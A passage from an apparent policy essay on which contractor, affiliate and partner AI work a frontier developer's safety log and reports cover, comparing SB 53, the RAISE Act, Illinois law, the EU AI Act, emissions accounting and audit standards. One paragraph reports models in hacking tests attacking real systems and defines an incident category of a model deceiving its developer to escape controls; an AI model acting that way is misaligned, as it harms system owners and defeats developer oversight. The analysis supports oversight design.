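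Enron used outside entities to improve its reported ratio of debt to assets, which lenders and rating agencies watched. An AI developer would have a similar reason to use contractors if a bad test result in its own log could delay a product worth billions of dollars, while the same result in a contractor's files could not. A manager could then keep the result out of the log without setting up a shell company, by asking the contractor to report by telephone.

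## Whose AI work the current laws and safety frameworks count

Whether a developer may leave a contractor's bad test result out of its reports depends mostly on four laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act. The three state laws require published safety documents, confidential summaries and reports of serious incidents, but not a log of training runs or tests. Because of these requirements, the laws' definitions are the closest thing the US has to a reporting boundary for AI work.

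California enacted its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in September 2025. New York's governor signed a rewritten RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026); the new wording is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois enacted its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although most of Illinois's duties for large developers start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as one template with a few variations, some of which affect outside work.

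| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | A person who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name |
| Who has heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates | Same | Same | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
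| What affiliates count towards | Revenue only | Revenue only | Revenue only | The definition has no affiliate clause |
| Can a group acting together be one "person"? | No such clause | Yes | Yes | No such clause |
| Where outside contractors appear | As evaluators | As evaluators | As evaluators, and in the yearly audit | In the words "has developed" |

### Affiliates and the missing definition of control

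All three state laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, but none of them defines control. US securities regulations contain almost the same definition of an affiliate, but they also define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contracts or other means.

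The definition of control matters most where one company has a large minority stake in another. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a frontier model, and a technology giant owns 49% of the start-up in non-voting shares, as Meta does with Scale AI. If control means holding most of the votes, the giant is not the start-up's affiliate and the start-up is not a large developer. If control can come from contracts, the start-up may well be a large developer, depending on what the giant can make it do.

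Joint ventures are an even harder case. Enron and CalPERS had an equal say in JEDI, so neither consolidated it. Two AI companies with equal shares in a venture could likewise argue that neither controls it, in which case the venture would be legally small if it had little revenue of its own. A regulator could reply that each partner has enough power over the venture to count as controlling it.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and could use that power to define control. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, including "large frontier developer", and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. "Affiliate" isn't one of the three, but the department could address it through the revenue test.

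Even a precise definition of control would do little to bring affiliates' work into a developer's reports, because the laws mention affiliates only in the revenue test. A research company with no sales counts as a large developer if it trains a frontier model and belongs to a group with $2 billion in revenue. It must then publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. A sister company that retrains the model or runs dangerous tests on it does not take on those duties merely because it is an affiliate. The research company's framework must cover its own frontier models, but the laws leave open whether those include a copy that the sister company has changed.

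New York and Illinois partly fill the gap by defining a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator could use that definition to treat two companies that train a model together as a single developer. This is the closest the state laws come to the post-Enron practice of looking past legal form. But neither law specifies how closely the members must cooperate or which of them would have to file the reports.

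Both states also make large developers file a statement of who owns them. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded company need only name owners of 50% or more. The statement does not cover subsidiaries, ventures or contractors, so a regulator would not have learned of Chewco from a similar statement by Enron. Developers must renew the statement when a frontier model changes owners. A non-exclusive licence like the one Microsoft took from Inflection does not transfer ownership, so it would not by itself require a renewal.

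### Adding up the computing

All three state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The rule is clear if one company does all of this work, but awkward when a company builds on someone else's model.

For example, company A trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and licenses it to company B, which trains it further with another 0.4 × 10^26. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, which is over the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who trains such a model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and A and B each used less than that.

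| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, counting only each company's own computing | Not covered | Not covered |
| California and New York, counting the original run towards B's total | Not covered | Covered |
| Illinois | Not covered | Probably covered |
| EU, if both companies market their models | Covered | Covered for the changed model |

On the narrow reading, a model above the threshold has no frontier developer. Illinois's definition omits the words about what the person has used, which makes it easier to count A's run towards B's total. California's law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad reading there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other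 people's models fall outside the New York law. That is surely right for a firm that puts a chatbot on its website, but it may not hold for B, which has retrained the model.

A corporate group could split a run in the same way, with one subsidiary doing the initial training and another the reinforcement learning. The laws add the subsidiaries' revenues together but have no clause that does the same for their computing power. In New York and Illinois, the "acting in concert" wording probably closes this gap. A California regulator would have to argue that the parent "initiated the training", or that the two subsidiaries were really one business.

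The state laws also do not address computing used to generate artificial training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count it towards a model's total, except when the data is publicly available. A contractor that used a large model to write billions of practice problems would therefore add to the developer's total in the EU, but it is unclear whether it would under the state laws.

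### Contractors and partners under the state laws

A large developer must publish a summary of the results of the risk assessments it carries out under its own framework, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. If the framework provides for a contractor's test, the result belongs in that summary. The developer has no clear duty to mention extra tests it commissions outside the framework. The contractor has no duties unless it also trains frontier models.

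The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection. (These laws define catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.) A manager who publishes a reassuring summary after hearing much worse results by telephone could put the company in breach. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception seems fair to a developer whose contractor withheld information, though it also slightly rewards a developer that doesn't ask. The reasonableness requirement limits that reward, since a regulator could argue that a careful company would have asked.

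Whether handing over a model triggers a report depends on what the recipient will do with it. The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Sending a model to Irregular for hacking tests is therefore not deployment. Giving a cloud partner an unreleased model for its own use probably is deployment, and the developer would then have to publish a transparency report even if the public never saw the model. It is unclear whether a sister company is a third party. If it isn't, its work with the model presumably counts as internal use, which is covered in confidential summaries instead.

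Probably none of the three laws would have required a report of the 2026 break-ins. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, and nobody has reported harm on that scale from the tests that Irregular built. One kind requires no actual harm, but the model must deceive its developer in order to escape the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this. The published accounts describe models that mistook real systems for part of the exercise or attacked them anyway, and none describes a model deceiving its developer.

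Illinois is the only state that explicitly names contractors, in a clause that requires the yearly independent auditor to assess how the developer, its employees and its contractors carry out the rules. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover "employees" responsible for safety risks, so an engineer at an outside testing company may not be protected.

### What "has developed" adds in the EU

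*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) summarises the AI Act's definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. The provider usually has the most duties.

If a developer pays a contractor to carry out an entire training run and then sells the model under its own brand, the state laws treat the contractor as having trained the model. The developer may have "initiated the training", depending on whether that phrase means commissioning a run or starting one. In the EU the developer is the provider, regardless of who operated the machines or how much of the contractor it owns. Moving the run into a shell company would not change that as long as the developer sold the model under its own name.

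The clause has a weak point, because it also depends on whose name is on the product. If the contractor marketed the model under its own brand, the contractor would become the provider, even if the developer had paid for everything and made every decision. A control test would cover that arrangement. If nobody marketed the model, the outcome would depend on whether somebody had put a system containing it into service.

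The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat development after the main training run as part of the same model's life if the provider does it or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. Outsourced fine-tuning therefore belongs to the provider's model, and the computing it uses counts toward that model's total. For a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but allow exceptions.

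As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In the example above, a third of A's total is about 0.27 × 10^26, so B's 0.4 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold. The AI Act generally limits such a company's duties to its own changes. This is sensible, because B may know little about how A trained the model, but it splits the record of the model's development between two sets of documents.

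Companies can also shift duties by changing roles. Yew and colleagues study what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct that satisfies the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and they expect companies to aim for whichever category of operator has lighter duties. Under the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk AI system can become its provider by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it, and the original provider then keeps only a duty to cooperate. A developer could use this rule to pass its main duties to a small partner that rebrands the system. The partner might know nothing about how the system performed in testing beyond what the developer chose to share.

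The incentive is real, though modest for a large company. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 per system and add as much as 17% to development costs. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, which encourages companies to satisfy the letter of the law. The paper's claims are mostly predictions supported by precedents from other fields, because there was little evidence of such behaviour under the AI Act when the paper was published.

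### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper find that the state laws cover internal use more explicitly than most rules but leave its boundary vague. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but California, New York and Illinois all use this phrase without defining "extensively". A model that a subsidiary uses every day to write code might qualify, depending on whether one measures hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the output.

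In the EU, putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that most general-purpose models in serious internal use would fall under the AI Act once a company had built them into such a system. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks signatories for detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for a model used only internally, regulators would mainly see a general description of safety procedures.

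Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover the use of AI to speed up commercial model development. Yew and colleagues think the text doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and warn that data or models from exempt projects can leak into products. The word "sole" supports Kwon and Casper's view, but a company could start a project as pure research and find a commercial use for it two years later. It would then have no compliance records for the early runs, which may matter most to the product's lineage.

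To tell whether the law applies to a company, regulators need to know how much computing it used and how it uses its models, but they often can't demand that information until the law does apply. The ownership statements in New York and Illinois at least identify the large developers, if those developers recognise themselves as such and file. California has no such register.

### The boundaries developers draw for themselves

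The state laws leave many of the remaining questions about whose AI work counts to each developer's safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and internal use, but it doesn't have to identify which subsidiaries, partners or acquired models it covers.

Developers' published frameworks have differed on these points, as three texts from 2025 illustrate:

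- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, required the company to document how models under its stricter safeguards would meet them even in a partner's computing environment.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covered models meant for release, and also agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance on earlier systems.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that had reached certain levels of skill at AI research.

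Anthropic's clause is the most useful for outside work because it applies wherever the model runs. All three concern the company's own models, and none seems to have had a general rule for a model trained jointly with a partner or brought in by an acquired team. Developers revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. A company that promises to cover every partner and contractor therefore risks fines that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. The laws would work better if developers had to list the outside organisations their framework covers and explain any omissions, because readers could then at least see when the coverage is narrow. Developers must already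 publish a justification for any material change to a framework, so a company that dropped a clause like Anthropic's would probably have to explain why.

### Regulating the company or the training run

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies. They regard training computing as an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding in 2024, although it almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The total is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether to include computing used for artificial data, a failed run that had to restart, or a new design that a regulated model helped to discover. And some of the worst risks, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable training method, aren't tied to any one model.

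They suggest regulating any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Although they don't discuss this effect, the trigger would also cover outside work. Payments to contractors and cloud companies are spending too, so a developer couldn't escape regulation by paying someone else to carry out the run.

A developer could try to divide the spending among several companies so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and reply that other fields of law have dealt with the same trick. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a sham company, and labour law can treat several firms as a single employer if they share management, ownership and operations. They add that few companies work at the frontier, so evasion would be obvious.

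Enron's history makes the last point less reassuring. Its partnerships with Fastow were in its public filings, and its auditor knew about them in detail, yet they stayed out of its accounts. A rule must also oblige someone to act on what they can see, and the paper's sample wording, which covers "an individual or entity", has no affiliate clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan write elsewhere of regulating closely related groups of companies, so they would presumably accept one. A shared-management test of the kind used in labour law would be a good place to start, because it is more specific than the word "control".

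The case for regulating models is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trained it. A spending threshold misses a small company that trains a harmful model cheaply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if harmful abilities become common. A rule about training runs also suits training done outside the developer, because a run is a definite event that leaves traces on somebody's machines, including billing records at the cloud company, no matter who owns the subsidiary that ordered it.

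Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models can argue that models are hard to tell apart. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update them, so a rule for each "new model" invites disputes about when one begins. These supporters would instead have the company report major changes in its abilities and risks at regular intervals, whatever it calls its models. This avoids having to define a model, but it lets the company decide which of its partners' work belongs in the report.

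The state laws already mix the two approaches, with a threshold based on a model's training and duties that fall on a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. Its drawback for outside work is that nobody has to report on a run unless it uses enough computing and that computing belongs to a person the law recognises as the developer. In the example of companies A and B, on the narrow reading, the model meets the computing threshold but nobody counts as its developer.

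## How to decide which outside AI work belongs in a developer's log

The state laws mostly leave developers to decide which outside work to log, so a company needs its own rule. The rule could depend on majority ownership, on control by any means, on power over the work combined with a significant share of its benefits or risks, or on whether the work is on the developer's models or their lineage.

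An invented developer, Larkfield, shows how much these four tests differ. It sells a language model, L-2, and is building a successor, L-3. Five outside parties are involved:

- A joint venture, 60% owned by Larkfield and 40% by a phone company, adapts L-2 for one country. Both owners must approve its budget and chief executive. Larkfield's staff run the adaptation, while the phone company's engineers use the venture to build an unrelated speech-recognition program.
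- An outside laboratory has $500 million in assets. Independent investors put in $15 million, or 3%, and hold all the votes. Larkfield advanced the rest, approves the training plans and has an exclusive licence to everything the laboratory makes. The laboratory trains part of L-3, and also a biology model that shares nothing with Larkfield's own.
- A cloud partner has a licensed copy of L-2's weights. It fine-tunes them (trains them further on a narrow set of examples) for its own customers and pays Larkfield a royalty.
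- A coding start-up, which Larkfield bought in March, had trained a small model before the sale. Larkfield used that model to write practice problems for L-3, and the start-up's team now works on L-3 too.
- An evaluation contractor with many other clients tests whether L-3 can break into computer systems.

Training L-3 takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, of which the laboratory carries out 0.7 × 10^26 and Larkfield 0.5 × 10^26. The threshold in the state laws is 10^26 operations.

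### Majority ownership

Anyone with the share register can apply this test in minutes, and it suits ordinary subsidiaries.

A test based on votes works badly for Larkfield. It covers everything the joint venture does, including the speech program, but not the laboratory, because Larkfield has no votes there. Larkfield would count 0.5 × 10^26 operations and the laboratory 0.7 × 10^26. This split, which took only $15 million of outside money to arrange, would keep both below the threshold even though L-3 exceeds it by 20%.

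### Control by any means

This test is whether the developer can get its way at the other organisation through votes, contracts, money or people. Larkfield probably controls the laboratory, since it supplies nearly all the money and approves the training plans. Its control of the joint venture is arguable, because the phone company can block the budget.

The control test is harder to apply than a shareholding threshold because control comes in degrees and much of the evidence is in contracts that outsiders can't see. It also gives one answer for a whole organisation. For example, Larkfield plainly doesn't control a contractor with many clients, yet the contractor's test of L-3 may be the most important outside work on the list.

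A company can pass this test on paper by keeping its real influence out of written agreements, as Enron may have done with its alleged promise to buy back LJM1's stake in the Brazilian power plant. Larkfield could likewise give up its right to approve training plans and still influence them, because the laboratory's directors would know that Larkfield is paying for next year's work.

### Power over the work plus a stake in it

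This test adapts the 2009 accounting rule for variable interest entities, but applies it to each piece of work instead of the whole entity. The developer would log a training run if it could make the decisions that most affect the result and would also either get a significant part of the benefit or bear a significant part of the loss.

A reviewer would ask who chose the data and the design, who could stop the run, who receives the weights, and who loses money if the run fails. For the laboratory's work, the answer is mostly Larkfield. At the joint venture, Larkfield directs the L-2 adaptation but not the speech program, so these questions divide the venture's work more sensibly than an ownership test would. The cloud partner's fine-tuning falls outside Larkfield's log because the partner chooses the data and the purpose, even though Larkfield earns a royalty. The contractor's work is a close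 call because Larkfield decides what to test and suffers if the results are wrong, but the contractor builds the test.

People can argue about which decisions matter most, as they do over Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Larkfield might claim that the laboratory's success depends mainly on its choice of researchers, which the laboratory makes itself. Larkfield could also write a 200-page training plan into the founding agreement and then give up every right to intervene. The laboratory's directors would formally be in charge but have almost nothing to decide. A reviewer should attribute decisions fixed in advance to whoever fixed them.

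### The activity itself

The activity test covers any work to train, change or test one of Larkfield's models, or to supply material that goes into one, regardless of ownership or money. Of the four tests, only this one clearly covers the cloud partner, the contractor and the start-up's work before the purchase.

It is hard to decide how far back a log should trace a model's lineage. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything a developer spends on a model, including "teacher" models whose outputs help to train it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out R1, a stronger model that had served as a teacher. But DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base version, so going by names alone, each model looks like an ancestor of the other. A log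 should therefore trace individual runs rather than model names.

Using a teacher model in this way, known as distillation, can also hide how capable a model is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can cut the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten, but cautions that the experiments behind the estimate were not designed to measure this. At that upper limit, someone could build a model about as good as L-3 with 0.12 × 10^26 operations. Giving that model a new name and describing it as a fresh start would satisfy the activity test in form only.

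The activity test can also miss outside work even when nobody is trying to evade it. It misses the laboratory's biology model because that model doesn't descend from any Larkfield model, although Larkfield paid for it and has the only licence.

| Work | Majority ownership | Control by any means | Power plus stake | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture: adapting L-2 | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
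| Joint venture: speech program | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| Laboratory: its part of L-3 | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory: biology model | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Cloud partner: fine-tuning L-2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up: model trained before the purchase | No | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up: work on L-3 since the purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor: hacking tests | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
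| Operations counted for L-3 (× 10^26) | 0.5 | Probably 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

### What greenhouse-gas accounting tried

Companies that report their greenhouse-gas emissions have long had to make a similar choice. Most follow the GHG Protocol, a set of standards from a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profits. Under the current rules, as listed in Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2025), a company must choose either equity share or control and apply that choice at every level of the organisation. Under equity share, it counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in each operation. If it chooses control, it must choose between financial control, which broadly follows the accounts, and operational control, which depends on who sets an operation's working policies.

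Choosing between equity share and control makes a modest difference for a subsidiary. In an example from Covington's *GHG Accounting Risk in Transactions and JVs*, a company that owns and financially controls 75% of a subsidiary reports 75% of the subsidiary's emissions under equity share and 100% under control. For a joint venture, the choice can completely change the reported share. Deloitte's *Control Approach* works through four invented ventures. The table's equity-share column is calculated from the ownership stakes Deloitte gives.

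| Venture | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

If each venture emitted 100 tonnes, the company would report 220, 250 or 200 tonnes, depending on the test. The totals are similar, even though the two control tests give different results for every venture. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that a different test would have replaced most of the emissions in it.

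Equity share is hard to apply to AI work because a log can't usefully contain 60% of a safety test, whereas tonnes of gas can be divided between owners. Computing can be divided, but that would invite abuse. If Larkfield's joint venture trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, Larkfield would count 0.9 × 10^26 and the phone company 0.6 × 10^26, both below the threshold.

The GHG Protocol's technical working group wants to drop equity share for other reasons. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions through CDP, a large disclosure programme, used it in 2023. The draft recommends financial control, defined as whatever the company consolidates in its accounts, but keeps operational control as an alternative. It also recommends separate figures for operations that a company runs but does not consolidate,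 where the accounts alone would give an incomplete picture.

That definition of financial control would be a poor model for AI logs because it carries over every judgement behind the accounts, including doubtful ones. The new wording for operational control is more useful because it covers a company with the "power or practical ability" to direct an operation, regardless of who legally owns it or has formal authority over it. It is also clearer than the state AI laws, which leave "control" undefined.

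These are still proposals. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for late 2028, about a year later than planned in 2025, so the 2004 edition still applies.

Climate Leaders' *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, which adapts the GHG Protocol for a voluntary US government programme, warns that a company using operational control may find it hard to show that its report is complete, because it probably has no list of financial assets to compare it with. A developer's log has the same problem under the power and activity tests, which cover more of what matters but leave the developer without a ready-made list from the share register.

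### A combined rule, applied in six steps

Larkfield should log any work that meets either the activity test or the power test. The activity test covers the contractor, the cloud partner and the start-up's old model, and the power test adds the laboratory's biology model. Larkfield should still examine any company it mostly owns, but it shouldn't skip a company just because its stake is below 50%.

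This is a wide boundary, and the main objections to it come up at particular steps.

#### 1. List the parties

Larkfield lists every organisation that it partly owns, funds or pays, that licenses technology to or from it, or that holds its weights. Its legal, purchasing and security departments can probably each supply part of the list. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities "in formal partnership", which prevents partners from splitting a run to stay under a threshold. A log should use a broader definition, because developers could otherwise avoid logging work by cooperating without a formal agreement.

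Larkfield can dismiss most of its suppliers by category, since caterers and landlords, for example, do not touch a model, its training data or its tests. This limits the cost of the step, which is a fair concern because a large developer may have thousands of suppliers.

#### 2. List the activities

For each remaining party, Larkfield lists the training runs, fine-tuning, data generation, tests and weight transfers. Listing by activity matters because one organisation can do both kinds of work, as the joint venture does.

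Abandoned runs belong on the list too. Casper and colleagues criticise advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to leave repeated computations and discarded branches out of a model's computing total. But they would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that such work doesn't push a developer over a legal threshold. That exemption makes sense for a computing total but not for a log, where it would remove the hacking tests. Larkfield can log an activity without counting its operations toward the threshold.

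A minimum size would further reduce the burden of logging. The draft greenhouse-gas rules would let companies leave out up to 1% of their direct emissions and up to 5% of the emissions they must report from suppliers, customers and other outside sources. The current standard advises against such minimums, partly because a company has to estimate its emissions to know they are small. Computing is easier to measure than emissions, so Larkfield could reasonably record very small experimental runs as a monthly total.

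The log should include tests of any size, because one bad result out of hundreds may be the one that matters. It should also include any fine-tuning of a released model. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning toward the US threshold in force when they wrote only if it uses more than 15% of the original computing, the level at which they estimate it measurably improves general performance. The cloud partner's fine-tuning would probably never come close to that level. But Casper and colleagues note that modest further work on a highly capable model can change its abilities substantially, so the log should include smaller runs too.

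#### 3. Apply the test

Most cases need only a sentence of explanation. The difficult ones need a short note on who chose the design, who could stop the work and who benefits, with the contracts attached. If it's still unclear whether the work belongs in the log, Larkfield should include it, because an unnecessary entry does little harm, while a missing one can mislead everyone who relies on the log.

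A developer has to stop tracing lineage somewhere, and public material is a sensible place to stop. Casper and colleagues would exempt the computing behind open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, because their history is often impossible to trace. They suggest that the exemption not cover anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months, so that a company can't publish a half-trained model and then claim the exemption for it. Larkfield can log the name, version and fingerprint of an open model it uses and go no further back, unless it made the model itself.

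#### 4. Assign who logs

Somebody has to keep the detailed record, and it will often not be Larkfield.

| Work | Who keeps the detail | What goes into Larkfield's log |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture: adapting L-2 | The venture | Each run, its test results and the version of L-2 used |
| Laboratory: both models | The laboratory | Each run and saved version, operations used, all test results |
| Cloud partner: fine-tuning | The cloud partner | Date, version of L-2, operations used, general purpose, whether anyone tested the result |
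| Start-up: old model | Larkfield, from copied files | One entry for the model, with the fingerprint of its files |
| Contractor: hacking tests | The contractor for the set-up, both for the results | Results, model version, and how the contractor connected the network |

Partners will object that their records contain trade secrets. The cloud partner's customers would not want Larkfield to see their data, and Larkfield doesn't need to. The five facts in the table are enough for a log entry, and an auditor can inspect the rest at the partner's offices. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and outsiders could get a redacted report. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

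A powerful partner may still refuse to report. Larkfield rents its computers from the cloud partner and can't easily threaten to leave. If the partner refuses, Larkfield should record that a partner holds L-2's weights and will not report what it does with them. Readers of the log will then know about the gap, and regulators might see how common such refusals are.

Antitrust law is a more serious constraint than secrecy in some cases. Competition rules in the US and the EU restrict what rivals may tell each other about prices, customers and plans, and a schedule of future training runs could well count as a plan. If the cloud partner sells its own models, it is Larkfield's rival as well as its supplier. The contractor may know the weaknesses of several competing models. Short entries about finished work probably carry little risk, and an independent record-keeper could hold anything more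 revealing. Lawyers should check the arrangement, but antitrust law isn't a reason to leave out an entry that only Larkfield and its auditor will read.

Double logging is mostly harmless. Climate Leaders allows two owners of one operation to count the same emissions under different tests, if each discloses which test it used. For safety tests, a second record is useful because a reader can compare the two. But adding up computation from both logs can count the same work twice. If the laboratory reports its 0.7 × 10^26 operations and Larkfield reports 1.2 × 10^26, a regulator adding the two gets 1.9 × 10^26 for a run of 1.2 × 10^26. Using the same identifier for a run in both logs avoids this, and also helps when the two companies know the model by different names.

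The burden on small suppliers is a good reason to assign most of the duties to Larkfield. An evaluation firm with ten employees can't run a separate logging system for each client. The GHG Protocol's working group has proposed similar relief for small companies outside mandatory disclosure rules, which would report only their three most relevant categories of outside emissions. The board that sets the standard had not considered the proposal when the draft came out.

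Larkfield could give the contractor a one-page form, pay for the time it takes to fill in, and accept estimates where exact figures aren't available. It should not write the contractor's records itself, because they would not be independent. Exempting suppliers based on their size would also be a mistake, because Larkfield could send its most awkward tests to a firm small enough to be exempt.

#### 5. Record exclusions with reasons

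Larkfield excludes only the speech program. Larkfield's log should state that the program shares no weights or training data with L-2 or L-3 and that the phone company's engineers direct it. An auditor could check both claims. "Not controlled by Larkfield" would be a much worse reason because it only states a conclusion. The log should also name the person who approved the exclusion.

Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. Under the draft greenhouse-gas rules, a company that departs from the recommended approach must explain why, and its explanation should compare what it financially controls with what it operates. A developer that prefers a majority-ownership test could likewise explain its choice and list what the wider tests would have added. In Larkfield's case, that list would include more than half the computing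 behind L-3.

The developer should record each decision to exclude outside work, and the reason for it, in the tamper-evident log. Otherwise someone could write a convenient reason after an accident and backdate it, much as Enron and LJM2 backdated the Talon hedges.

#### 6. Reopen the decision on set events

A boundary decision can be right in January and wrong by June. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, with extra reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident. For a log's boundary, the events should include at least:

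- a purchase or sale of any party on the list, including a rival's purchase of a contractor;
- a new licence, or a change in who may use a model;
- a transfer of weights to anyone who did not have them before;
- a new source of funding, or a loan that replaces equity;
- the use of excluded work in one of the developer's models.

Larkfield should also review the whole list once a year, because people forget to report events.

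Reopening a decision often means logging old work. Larkfield can't insert last year's runs into a hash chain without breaking it, so it adds a new entry with today's date that describes the earlier run and gives its true date. For the start-up, the sale agreement should require the seller to hand over its training and test records when the deal closes, because antitrust law may limit what the companies can exchange before then, and people who know where the files are may leave soon afterwards.

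If the phone company later offers recordings transcribed by its speech program as training data for Larkfield's next model, the exclusion ends that day. Larkfield then needs to know how the phone company collected the recordings and tested the program, going back to the start. It will get that information much more easily if the joint-venture agreement gave it the right to ask.

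## How to check that no outside AI work is missing from the log

To find tests missing from Larkfield's log, an auditor has to start from records that Larkfield didn't write, such as a contractor's invoice, and look for the matching log entry. Checking the evidence behind existing entries won't reveal a test that nobody logged.

Financial auditors decide where to start by asking which error is more likely. Companies tend to overstate sales, so an auditor picks sales from the books and looks for proof of delivery. Companies tend to understate debts, so the auditor starts with lenders and suppliers and checks that the books include what the company owes them. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, a test's relevance depends partly on whether it looks for overstatement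 or understatement. An AI developer would be tempted to leave a bad test result out of the log, so its auditor should look for understatement.

### What US audit standards require

Related parties are people and organisations close to a company, such as its executives, main shareholders and affiliates, that may deal with it on special terms. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2410*, an auditor first asks managers to name them and to explain the business purpose of each deal. The auditor must then test whether the managers' list is accurate and complete. This includes reading the minutes of board and shareholder meetings and questioning other people who are likely to know, such as in-house lawyers and the staff who process the transactions.

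If something suggests that a party is missing from the list, asking managers about it isn't enough. An auditor who finds a missing party must work out why nobody disclosed it, consider looking for others, and consider whether the omission points to fraud.

An appendix to the standard suggests where hints may turn up, including tax filings, lawyers' invoices, side agreements and executives' expense claims. It also describes suspicious kinds of deal, and several match Enron's. They include a sale the company reverses soon after the reporting date, as with the Polish power plant, and money advanced to a buyer so it can pay.

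A confirmation is a written reply from an outside party to the auditor about a fact in the accounts, such as a bank balance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly. For cash, the auditor must either do this or look at the outside party's own records, for example on the bank's secure website. Several of the detailed rules would suit AI work:

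- A blank form, which the outside party fills in itself, may give better evidence than a form that already contains the company's figure, although fewer people reply to blank ones.
- A form that calls for a reply only if the outside party disagrees is not enough by itself.
- A spoken answer counts as no answer.
- The auditor must consider anything that suggests the outside party has a reason to mislead.

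The PCAOB reported in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, that its inspectors were still finding problems with confirmations and that it had taken action against auditors who failed to keep control of the process.

### Wirecard's forged confirmations

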